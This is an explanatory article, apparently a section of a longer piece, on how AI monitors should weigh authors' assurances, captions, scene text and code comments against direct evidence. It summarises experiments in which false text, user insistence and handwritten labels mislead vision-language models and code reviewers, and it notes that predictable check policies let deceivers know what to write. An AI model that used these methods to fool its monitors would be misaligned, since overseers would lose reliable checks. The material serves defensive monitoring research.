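Suppose that following the order number through the whole codebase costs $40 in computing and delay, finds a flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time, and saves $1,000 when it does. The check is worth running if the chance of a flaw is above 5%. With no deceivers, the chance is 3.4% and the check saves only $27 on average, so the monitor should skip it. If deceivers are behind one flawed change in five, the check saves $72 on average, so the monitor should run it. The code and the comment are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how common the monitor thinks deceivers are. If the flaw would expose every customer's records and cost $100,000, the monitor should check in both cases.

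*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general principle, that a check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. It considers an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If the stakes are higher still and the available check is unreliable, even a reassuring result may not justify going ahead, and the agent should then decline without checking. In the monitor example, a clean result from the 80% check lowers a 9% chance of a flaw to about 2%. If the possible loss were $1 million, the expected loss would still be about $19,000, so the monitor might as well escalate the change without checking first.

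Wang and colleagues built a system that chooses its checks this way and tested it on simulated tasks. It spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. By their measure, neither approved a harmful action, and the new system let 44% of actions go ahead, compared with 39% for the fixed policy.

A comment that names the file and function to look at can make a check cheaper, even if the monitor gives the comment no weight as evidence. If the comment cuts the cost of the check from $40 to $2, the check is worth running even when the chance of a flaw is 3%. The monitor still has to follow the order number from the web address to the query, because the function may exist and work correctly but not run on this page.

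*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from an agent's finished run, turns them into checks, carries out the checks, and records the evidence and whatever it could not settle. On 445 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks for agents, it judged success more accurately than the best competing method, in which a language model scores the run. In one case, a program earned the benchmark's reward despite violating the task's stated acceptance condition, and the system produced a counterexample that anyone could rerun.

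The formula leaves out how checks affect authors. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points to a large literature on tax compliance and inspection games, which studies how the prospect of an audit deters misreporting. If a monitor never checks changes that carry a certain assurance, deceivers know what to write. Checking a few of these changes at random takes more effort than the formula allows for, but it makes lying riskier.

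### Admissions and boasts

Suppose the comment had read "I haven't validated the order number." Authors might write that on 10% of flawed changes and 0.5% of safe ones. In the safe cases, another part of the program validates the number without the author knowing. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the chance of a flaw rises from 17% to 81%. If deceivers write one flawed change in five and never include this comment, the ratio falls only to 16 and the chance to 77%. The same deceivers removed most of the assurance's value. An admission is more robust because a dishonest author who wants approval has little reason to fake one.

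American courts have a rule based on the same idea. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (text published by Indiana University) makes an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable as a witness (Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals, 2015). In a criminal case, other circumstances must also support a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

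Judges look closely at what the speaker stood to lose. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit (1981), repeated a warning that when people in custody admit guilt while implicating someone else, the statement may serve their own interests. The Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) requires courts to apply the exception to each remark separately. A monitor could do the same when an agent reports, "I skipped two slow tests, but everything else is fully verified." The admission about the skipped tests deserves extra weight, but it shouldn't make the ordinary assurance that follows more believable than the agent's record warrants.

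### Where the probabilities come from

The percentages in the example are invented, and a real monitor will rarely have the true ones. But it needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, which Good thought was easier to judge than each probability separately, and a rough range may be enough. If the only available estimate is that deceivers write at most a fifth of flawed changes, the chance of a flaw is between 3% and 9%. With $100,000 at stake, the check is worthwhile anywhere in that range. With $1,000 at stake, the break-even point of 5% falls inside the range, so better estimates would be useful.

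A company can get better estimates by recording how claims turn out when it checks them. It has to choose some of those checks at random. Otherwise its records will cover mainly the claims that looked suspicious and include few that the monitor believed.

The result of a test or a later bug report is a better basis for trusting a source than how well its claims fit what the monitor already thinks. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) reports simulations of agents that adjusted their trust according to how well claims fit their beliefs. They behaved much like agents whose trust never changed, and did somewhat worse when their sources were reliable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that a form of confirmation bias arises in a model of people who are unsure how far to trust their information. If a monitor adjusted its trust by this kind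 of fit and misread a certain kind of query, it would lose trust in every author who correctly called such a query safe, and would then have even less reason to correct its mistake.

Good proved that a reader should expect free evidence to help on average, but also that someone with different probabilities may expect it to do the reader harm. If a monitor uses the first row of the table when the last row is true, the comment will lead it to put the chance of a flaw at 3% instead of 26%. It would do better to ignore the comment and stay at 17%. If deceivers are a serious possibility and nobody has measured how often they write an assurance, the monitor should set the ratio at 1 and use the comment only to decide where to look.

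## When a text contradicts an image

Images make it simple to test how models weigh a claim against evidence. An experimenter can pair a photograph with a sentence that contradicts it, blur the photograph or garble the sentence by a chosen amount, and see which one the model follows. Most of these experiments ask everyday questions, such as what colour a bus is. A monitor faces the same conflict when a photograph of a shelf doesn't match the stock record, or when a screenshot doesn't match the author's description of the page.

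### False descriptions

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to name. Each question came with a text that supported the right answer, a text that supported a wrong one, or an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text might be wrong. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models, in per cent, with the image alone and with false text added.

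| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67 → 68 | 87 → 85 | 56 → 49 | 90 → 90 |
| GPT-4o | 78 → 71 | 85 → 74 | 59 → 41 | 89 → 90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 → 52 | 69 → 38 | 52 → 24 | 89 → 85 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 → 51 | 91 → 58 | 55 → 29 | 90 → 86 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76 → 49 | 74 → 38 | 45 → 33 | 87 → 41 |

A model that read images accurately could still be misled by false text. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, was the most accurate of the ten on photographs and documents when given only the image, but it lost more than 30 points on each when false text was added. All ten models lost accuracy on the maths problems, which were also the questions they answered least accurately from the image alone.

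True text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on photographs from 78% to 89%, so a model that ignored all text would have lost some accuracy. A good model should follow true text more often than false text. Deng and colleagues tested this on questions where a model gave different answers from the text alone and the image alone, and counted how often it followed the text when it had both. On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true text 86.3% of the time and false text 85.5% of the time, so it was hardly using the picture to tell true text from false. The figures for GPT-4o were 69% and 27%, and for Claude Sonnet 50% and 10%.

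Larger models relied less on text. The version of LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) followed false text 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the version with 7 billion. Phi-3.5 relied on the text more when it came before the image. Text that seemed relevant to the question influenced the models more than plainly irrelevant text, even when neither had anything to do with the image. Changing Qwen2-VL-7B's instructions from focusing on the text to focusing on the image only reduced its preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on examples with misleading text worked much better.

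Irrelevant text barely reduced accuracy on photographs, but it could reduce accuracy a lot on web pages, where the text was normally the page's own HTML. When random Wikipedia sentences replaced the HTML, Phi-3.5's accuracy at naming the brand fell from 84% to 16%.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, because developers build vision-language models from language models trained on far more pure text than text paired with images. They derive an upper limit on a model's expected error with images, and one term in it grows with the share of pure text in the training data. That fits their explanation, but an upper limit can't show what caused the bias.

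### A user who insists

In Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, the user contradicts the image. The experiment used 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all 11 models had answered correctly. The user then argued for a wrong option. After one such message, average accuracy dropped by 48.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the right answer 85% of the time and GPT-4o 70%, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so only 27% and 16% of the time. Later messages had less effect than the first.

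Here too, skill at the original task was a poor guide to whether a model would keep its right answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered 87% of a larger set of 2,000 questions correctly, but after four rounds it kept only 18% of its right answers. When InternVL3-8B changed its answer, it was often very confident in the wrong one. A reminder in the system prompt to examine the image carefully raised the accuracy of the four commercial models by 4 to 9 points.

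The 48.2% is probably higher than an ordinary mistaken caption would produce. The messages were persuasive arguments for the wrong option that the models had found most plausible, and the experimenters had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Some of the effect also seems to be obedience. GPT-4o kept 80% or more of its answers when the message offered some support for the wrong option, but only 26% when the message was mostly insistence. Insistence is not evidence about the photograph, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may explain this weakness. A monitor might resist such pressure better if it received the claims as material to review, not as messages from its user.

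### When the text should win

In both experiments, following the false text counts as an error because the experimenters knew that the image was right. A monitor doesn't know in advance which source is right. It should trust a clear stock record over a blurred photograph of the shelf, but it should be less ready to trust the record over a sharp photograph. An experiment has to vary the quality of both sources to distinguish good judgement from bias.

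*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired each of 229 charts with a written report that supported a different answer. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, behaved fairly sensibly. When the chart was slightly blurred, they followed the report in only 3.5% and 14%, respectively, of the answers that matched one source or the other. When the blur was heavy, they followed the report much more often.

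GPT-5.6-Luna behaved differently on arithmetic, when Ghosh and colleagues showed it one problem as a picture of text and a different problem as ordinary text. When both were perfectly legible, 60% to 66% of the answers that matched either problem matched the one in ordinary text. *Grounding on Request* (2026) also found that a model's default preference changes with the benchmark. All three models it tested favoured text on one set of questions, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two other sets.

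A model that follows the text in some of these tests may be giving text too much weight, or the text may have been clearer to it than the image. Counting how often the model follows each source can't show which explanation is right.

### Strength of evidence and weight

Psychologists had the same difficulty with human senses. Later experiments found that another sense could take over when people's sight was degraded, even though sight seems to dominate hearing when a ventriloquist's voice appears to come from the puppet. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) applies the mathematics that came out of that work to models.

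Each of their items has a question q, a text t that supports one answer, a_T, and an image v that supports another, a_V. The quantity to explain is how strongly the model prefers the text's answer when it has both sources:

s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)]

This is a natural log-odds. It is positive when the model favors the text's answer and negative when it favors the image's. Barua and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each answer, averaged so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

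They then put the same question to the model three more times. With neither source, the log-odds between the two answers is π_0, the model's prior preference. With only the text it is s_T, and with only the image it is s_V. Subtracting the prior leaves the evidence that the model gets from each source by itself:

e_T = s_T − π_0

e_V = s_V − π_0

Since the image supports the other answer, e_V is normally negative. If the model treated the sources as independent and gave each its full weight, it would just add the evidence to the prior, for the reason given in the previous section. Barua and colleagues allow for bias by giving each source a weight:

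s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

The weights β_T and β_V describe how strongly the model relies on text and image evidence when it has both. A weight of 1 means the source counts as much alongside the other as it does alone. Each model has one pair of weights for a whole set of questions, while e_T and e_V vary from question to question. Blurring a photograph therefore changes e_V but not β_V.

Suppose a monitor checks building sites. It receives a photograph of some scaffolding and a note from the site manager that the guard rail is fitted. Without either, it has no opinion, so π_0 = 0. The note alone would give e_T = 3, which is odds of about 20 to 1 that the rail is there. The photograph alone would give e_V = −2, or about 7 to 1 that it isn't. The monitor weights images more heavily than text, with β_T = 0.7 and β_V = 0.9. With both in front of it,

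s_J = 0.7 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0 = 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3

The monitor estimates a chance of about 57% that the rail is fitted, so it follows the note. It does so even though it gives the photograph more weight, because the note is clearer. This answer alone therefore doesn't show that the monitor trusts text too much. With both weights at 1, the sum would be 3 − 2 = 1, and the chance would be 73%. If a sharper photograph gave e_V = −3, the sum under the monitor's actual weights would be −0.6, and the chance would be about 35%.

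### How well the equation fits

Barua and colleagues tested the equation on 2,765 conflicting items from three sets of questions, about scanned documents, ordinary photographs and real-world scenes such as streets. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced words in each text with random ones at six levels, from none to all, giving 36 combinations per item. They fitted the two weights using only the combinations in which at least one source was intact, then used them to predict the model's preferences on new items with both sources degraded.

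The table shows how much of the variation in s_J each rule predicted (R², where 1 would be perfect), averaged over the three sets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
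| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, free prior and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The first rule did worst for every model, so the models seem to blend the two sources rather than pick one. The second did clearly worse than the third, so the weights matter. Adding the interaction, which lets the effect of the text depend on how strong the image is, improved the fit very little. Giving the prior its own weight also changed little. Gemma3-4B fits less well than the other models in all three versions with fitted weights, which means the equation leaves out something about that model.

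The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the texts so that they gave weaker and weaker support. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with a loss in R² of at most 0.021. This is good evidence that the weights describe a stable pattern in how a model treats each kind of source.

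On undamaged items, the text supplied between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, for every model and every set of questions. The texts stated an answer outright, while the models had to work out the answer from the image. This can explain much of what looks like blind faith in text. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight in all three sets, yet it leaned towards the image only on documents. On the real-world scenes, its image evidence was so much weaker that it usually followed the text anyway. On documents, even slight blur made it switch to the text, presumably because blur quickly makes small print unreadable.

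The equation predicts a score, which does not always match a model's final answer. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options did not affect the choice.

A more serious limit for a monitor is that e_T measures how far a text moves the model, which can be very different from how likely the text is to be true. A site manager who never looked at the scaffolding can write "the guard rail is fitted" as clearly as one who checked it. Both notes would have the same e_T, and a model with both weights at 1 would be equally convinced by either. Blur and garbled words make a source harder to read, but false assurances are usually legible. Even a monitor that handled blur perfectly would still need to know who wrote the note and how often that person's notes had been right.

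### The ideal observer and the swapped pairs

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) reports a similar test on four other open models. The questions are about the objects, colours and positions in photographs, and the text is a short document of the kind a search system might retrieve. The misleading version of the document replaces the right answer with a closely related wrong one. Basavaraj and Chandel compared the models with an ideal observer, which adds the evidence from the image and the document, giving each a weight of 1. They measured what a model gets from the document alone by showing it the document with a blank grey image.

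Noise in such measurements makes fitted weights come out too small. Basavaraj and Chandel asked the model each question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and used the difference between the answers to correct for this shrinkage. They tested the method on simulated models whose true weights they knew, and it recovered those weights closely.

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Follows text in both | Follows image in both | Same answer in both | Right answers abandoned |
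|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 | 56% | 16% | 28% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 | 18% | 47% | 35% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 | 15% | 52% | 33% | 35% |

The first column of figures shows that the two LLaVA models over-weighted text relative to images, InternVL3 did the reverse, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. None matched the ideal observer, because every weight was below 1. Even LLaVA-Interleave, which leaned most towards text, gave text a weight of 0.78 and images 0.59.

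The next three columns come from 816 pairs of items, which Basavaraj and Chandel matched so that the two items in each pair are the reverse of each other. In the building site example, one item would be a photograph of scaffolding without a rail and a note that the rail is fitted, and the other would be a photograph of scaffolding with a rail and a note that it is missing. A monitor that trusts notes answers "fitted" to the first and "missing" to the second, while one that trusts photographs does the opposite. A monitor that favours "fitted" regardless of the photograph or the note would give that answer both times, so on the first item alone it would seem to trust the note.

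In the experiment, 28% to 41% of pairs were of this last kind. For LLaVA-1.6, they were as common as the pairs in which it followed the text both times. In a monitor, a preference like this would appear as a shift in its decision criterion. The monitor would be more likely to approve scaffolding with or without a note, so removing the notes would not correct this. Some of these pairs may reflect uncertainty, though, because a model guessing at random would give the same answer to both items half the time.

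The last column gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly with a clear image and a true document, but for which it switched to the document's answer when the document was false. All four models answered 92% to 94% of questions correctly under the original conditions, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them. Basavaraj and Chandel conclude that much of the original accuracy came from the document rather than the image.

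InternVL3 leaned towards images and still abandoned 35% of its correct answers. Barua and colleagues' equation explains how this can happen, since clear enough text can prevail even when a model gives images more weight. The two accounts also agree that adding up the evidence at full weight predicts models' behaviour poorly, and that the balance between text and image differs a lot between models. But Basavaraj and Chandel treat a departure from the ideal observer as a fault, which they call "knowledge inertia" if it favours text and "sensory capture" if it favours the image. Barua and colleagues use the weights to describe what models do and don't claim that any particular weights are rational. Their view suits monitors better, because the right weight for a text depends on its author, and neither experiment told the models anything about the author.

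### From small models to strong monitors

Both sets of weights come from small open models, with at most about 12 billion parameters. This is partly because the method needs the probabilities a model gives to particular answers, which companies often don't reveal. The experiments show that one simple rule can describe several families of models, and they give developers a way to test their own monitors, but they can't provide the weights for the strongest monitors of late 2026. Weights can change with size even within a family. Gemma3-4B weighted text and images about equally or leaned slightly towards text, while Gemma3-12B leaned towards images on all three sets of questions.

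Stronger models seem to resist false text better. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, added two or three false claims to the captions of scientific figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the figures about as well as before, whereas the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal showed almost no resistance. But when Basavaraj and Chandel gave 500 of their items to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, it abandoned 34% of its correct answers, about the same as InternVL3. They couldn't calculate how much weight it gave each source, so it is unclear whether it relies too much on text or the documents were simply clearer to it. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that also includes video and sound, reports a large gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro when sources conflict.

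A model can also resist false captions and still be unreliable about what it sees. Oamen and colleagues made individual labels in the figures unreadable by blurring them. When asked about these labels, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one figure it read a blurred "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", which wasn't a category in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about as good at describing figures, expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases. A monitor should treat an unreadable label as almost no evidence. If it invents a reading instead, it may use that reading to reject a true claim.

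Most of these tests required the model to choose an answer, but a monitor can also report that its sources disagree. Basavaraj and Chandel tested a simple version of this, in which the model answers once with the document and once without it, and abstains if the answers differ. With misleading documents, this raised InternVL3's accuracy from 54% to 82% on the questions it still answered, which were 62% of the total. Using the image-only answer whenever the two differed raised its accuracy to 73% without leaving any questions unanswered. But when the document was true and the image badly blurred, falling back on the image-only answer cut accuracy from 97% to 44%, so a monitor that uses this policy needs a way to detect when an image is too poor to rely on.

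## Labels and signs inside the scene

Suppose the photograph of the scaffolding comes without a note, but a tag hanging from one of the poles reads "inspected, safe to use". Researchers call writing that is physically part of a pictured scene "scene text". It is a special case because it is a written claim that reaches the monitor as part of the direct evidence. Anyone with a pen and access to the site could have written the tag. A monitor can ignore a caption or a document and look only at the picture, but it can't ignore the tag as easily because the tag is in the picture.

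### How a written word changes what a model sees

The problem first became well known in CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP classified them as whatever was written on the labels. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) recount in *Not What You Asked For* that Goh and colleagues described this as "reading first, looking later". CLIP still matters because many vision-language models use it or a close relative to process images.

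CLIP has two networks, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that each image's list would be close to the list for its own caption and far from those for other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possibility, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and CLIP picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. But a picture of the word "taxi" also fits a caption about taxis, so putting a note reading "taxi" beside a clock moves the image's list closer to the taxi caption's. In one such photograph, a CLIP-type model gave "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%.

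*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how information about the word moves through the image network. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, plus one that summarizes the whole image. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary. CLIP compares only the final summary with the captions.

After each layer, Hufe and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recover the object, or the written word, from the summary. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to recover in the first half of the network, then became much easier, and by the last layer the classifier identified it more than 99% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they calculated a score for each one, averaged here over many images:

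T = attention to patches with writing ÷ attention to all patches

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word became easy to recover only after those layers. One of these heads also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs.

A high score could have been a coincidence, so Hufe and colleagues also made each head direct a chosen share of its attention, α, to the summary itself and divide the remaining 1 − α among the patches in the original proportions. Raising α let less information from the patches reach the summary and made the model more likely to name the object and less likely to name the written word, so these heads help cause the mistake.

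### How large the effect is now

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of real photographs for testing this, with 1,162 pictures of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In a second version of every picture, the note is blank. The model has to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the written words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes lowered it more.

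The models varied widely around that average. One network design scored from 68% to 92% with the words present, depending on its training data. The 13 models trained on the fewest examples lost less than a point, presumably because they had barely learned to read. They were also worse at recognising the objects when the notes were blank.

Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same choice to vision-language models that answer questions in words. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with a CLIP model in the first row for comparison.

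| Model | Blank note | Note with a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP model in the first row, but the larger one was right far more often. A better language model can apparently identify a clock correctly even when "taxi" is written next to it. Replacing the CLIP model with a more robust one didn't help a smaller LLaVA model, though the experimenters tried only one replacement. Adding a warning about misleading text to the prompt also made little difference.

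Newer models do better on sticky notes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini chose correctly on 99.1% of the same photographs, LLaVA-OneVision-8B on 92.9%, and InternVL3.5-8B on only 78.7%. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 87% on one harder set of images with misleading text, and 55% on another. Editing the text in the second set raised its accuracy to 77%, so the text must have caused many of the mistakes. In *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), displaying a wrong answer on video frames lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 74.1% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 42.7% to 7.1%. Resistance to a word on a sticky note is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist other writing.

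Even strong models may read only part of what is written. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each contain two overlapping texts, one drawn in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read both in 96% of the images. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text, but none read the shaded text completely in more than 1% of images, even when told it was there. Most often they made up something unrelated instead. When the experimenters shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time. A monitor might miss a faint "void" stamp across a certificate in the same way. Checking a smaller copy as well might help.

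### A robot that fetched the word

Iranmanesh and Liu studied what happens when a machine acts on this kind of mistake. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and take it to another place. The robot's own object detector is not vulnerable to writing, so they added CLIP, which some other robots use, to identify the objects. Without any stickers, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at putting the object down. They repeated those 59 tasks with a sticker in the room naming the object the robot was looking for. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 68%.

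In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot mistook the sticker itself for the named object, and in the other three it mistook a knife in front of the sticker for that object. So the experiment mostly shows a robot mistaking the word "cup" for a cup, rather than mistaking a labelled vase for one. CLIP scored how well each thing in view matched the name. The right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so Iranmanesh and Liu set the threshold at 0.28. But a sticker with the right name scored about as high as the right object, so no threshold could separate them.

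The robot saved each identification in a map of the home and never checked it again. In several runs it identified the sticker, explored for a while, and then came back for it because of the saved entry. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest requiring several views before the robot saves an identification, treating anything with printed text on it as doubtful, and running CLIP again just before the robot picks something up. They didn't test these remedies. Running CLIP again would probably fail on its own whenever the sticker is still in view, because CLIP would read the same word. Checking the object's shape would be a more independent test, since a sticker is flat and a cup isn't.

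### What it costs to ignore writing

The simplest defence is to stop the model from reading. Hufe and colleagues switched off the heads that carry written words into the summary, which made up between 4.5% and 10% of all heads. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on photographs with a wrong word added and barely changed on the ordinary versions. The defence also worked on a CLIP-based model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. On one set of images, misleading labels had cut its accuracy from 84% to 62%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81%.

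This protection makes the models much worse at reading, and their accuracy on a test of word recognition fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Blurring all the text that a detector finds protected the models even better on the photographs with added words, but it has the same drawback. A monitor that checks a warehouse or a pharmacy needs to read hazard signs, dosage labels and expiry dates. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests a defence on images with writing such as street signs and engraved metal plates, which a monitor should often read in a real scene.

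Switching off heads also does little for newer vision-language models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to find the heads. Switching them off raised one CLIP model's accuracy on misleading images from 53% to 76%, but in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, the average gain was never more than 1.7 points. One likely reason is that these models pass all the patches to the language model, not just the summary, so the word can still reach it.

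Ideally, the monitor could choose when to read. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that takes instructions in words. The network was more robust to misleading labels when instructed to ignore text, and much better at recognising text when instructed to read it. A monitor with such a network could look at an object once for its appearance and once for its label, then compare the results.

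### Editing only the text that could sway the answer

Lu and colleagues tried a more selective defence, which also works with commercial models whose internals are hidden. They first tested which changes to misleading text help most. Changing its appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised two models' average accuracy from 57% to 65%. Removing or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% they scored on images without the text.

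The QuISE method first finds the text in an image and asks the model which parts could affect its answer to the question. It then makes two copies of the image and replaces those parts with words unrelated to the question or the picture, using different words in each copy. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image. When someone asks what a street sign says, the edited copies should produce different answers, so QuISE will keep the original one.

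On 8,558 misleading images, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 47% to 78% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 73% to 86%. Across the four models tested, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the text and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. Asking the models to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong.

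On clean images, QuISE didn't turn a single right answer into a wrong one in 9,006 attempts when the models had to recognise aircraft, food and other objects. But when the question required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal performance. Deleting the selected text kept 37 to 42 percentage points less than QuISE across three models. With only one edited copy and no check for agreement, Qwen2.5-VL kept 40%.

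A monitor could lose more than a fifth, because many of its questions have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose it asks whether a drum can safely stand next to a heater, and the drum has a genuine "flammable" label. That label could sway the answer, so QuISE would replace it with irrelevant words. Both copies would then show an ordinary drum, the model might answer "yes" to both, and QuISE would accept that answer. This can happen because QuISE looks for text that influences the answer, whether or not the text is true. A monitor could more safely use the same edits as a test. If removing the label changes its verdict, the monitor should find out where the label came from before relying on it.

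### When a label is evidence about its object

Like a comment in code, a label shows that someone wrote it, but it is evidence about the object it's attached to only if it is more likely to be there when it is true than when it is false.

How strongly the tag on the scaffolding counts as evidence of safety depends on how the site handles its tags. Suppose 95% of safe scaffolds have one. If inspectors keep the tags locked away, perhaps 2% of unsafe scaffolds also have one, and seeing a tag divides the odds of danger by almost 48. If the tags lie in an open box and workers hang them up, perhaps 60% of unsafe scaffolds have one, and seeing a tag divides the odds by only 1.6. A photograph of the scaffold could look identical in both cases. A tag number that matches an entry in the inspector's own register would help a lot, but neat printing wouldn't settle the matter, since anyone can print a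 label.

The monitor also has to ask whether the label belongs to the object and whether the photograph can show the fact directly. A pill's dose and a tin's expiry date usually can't be seen without a label, so a manufacturer's label on a sealed package may be the best evidence available. But a refilled bottle may still have its old label. When the object's appearance can answer the question, as with the clock, the monitor should give the writing little weight. If the question is about the writing itself, such as whether there is an exit sign above a door, the photograph is direct evidence.

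The monitor should treat warnings and reassurances differently, because wrongly believing a reassurance can do more harm than wrongly believing a warning. If someone has written "do not climb" on cardboard, the monitor has no proof of a fault, but it can ask for an inspection before anyone goes up. A "safe to use" tag shouldn't lead it to skip a check it would otherwise make. If the photograph clearly shows that the guard rail is missing, the monitor should flag the scaffolding even if the tag is genuine, because someone may have removed the rail after the inspection.

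## Comments, author names and earlier verdicts in code review

A photograph often can't show whether scaffolding is safe, so it is hard to say how much a monitor should have trusted the tag. Code allows a cleaner test because comments and author names don't affect how a program runs. Researchers can change all the wording around a piece of code without changing what it does. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) notes that a vulnerability is "present or absent regardless of how the change is described." If only the wording changes and a monitor's verdicts shift by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible.

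The test still has limitations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that code settles what a program does but not always what it should do, which comments and names may convey. Experimenters also tend to count any flag on a repaired program as a false alarm, although the program may have other flaws. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 such flags by hand, about a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the repair.

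### False comments on short samples

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long and each with one known flaw. Each program came in up to eight versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and three had accurate, neutral or subtly wrong ones. Another had false assurances, for example that a security team had already approved the code, and the last three had more elaborate versions of these assurances. The table compares the code without comments to the code with ordinary false assurances, the only comparison that Thornton ran on all eight models.

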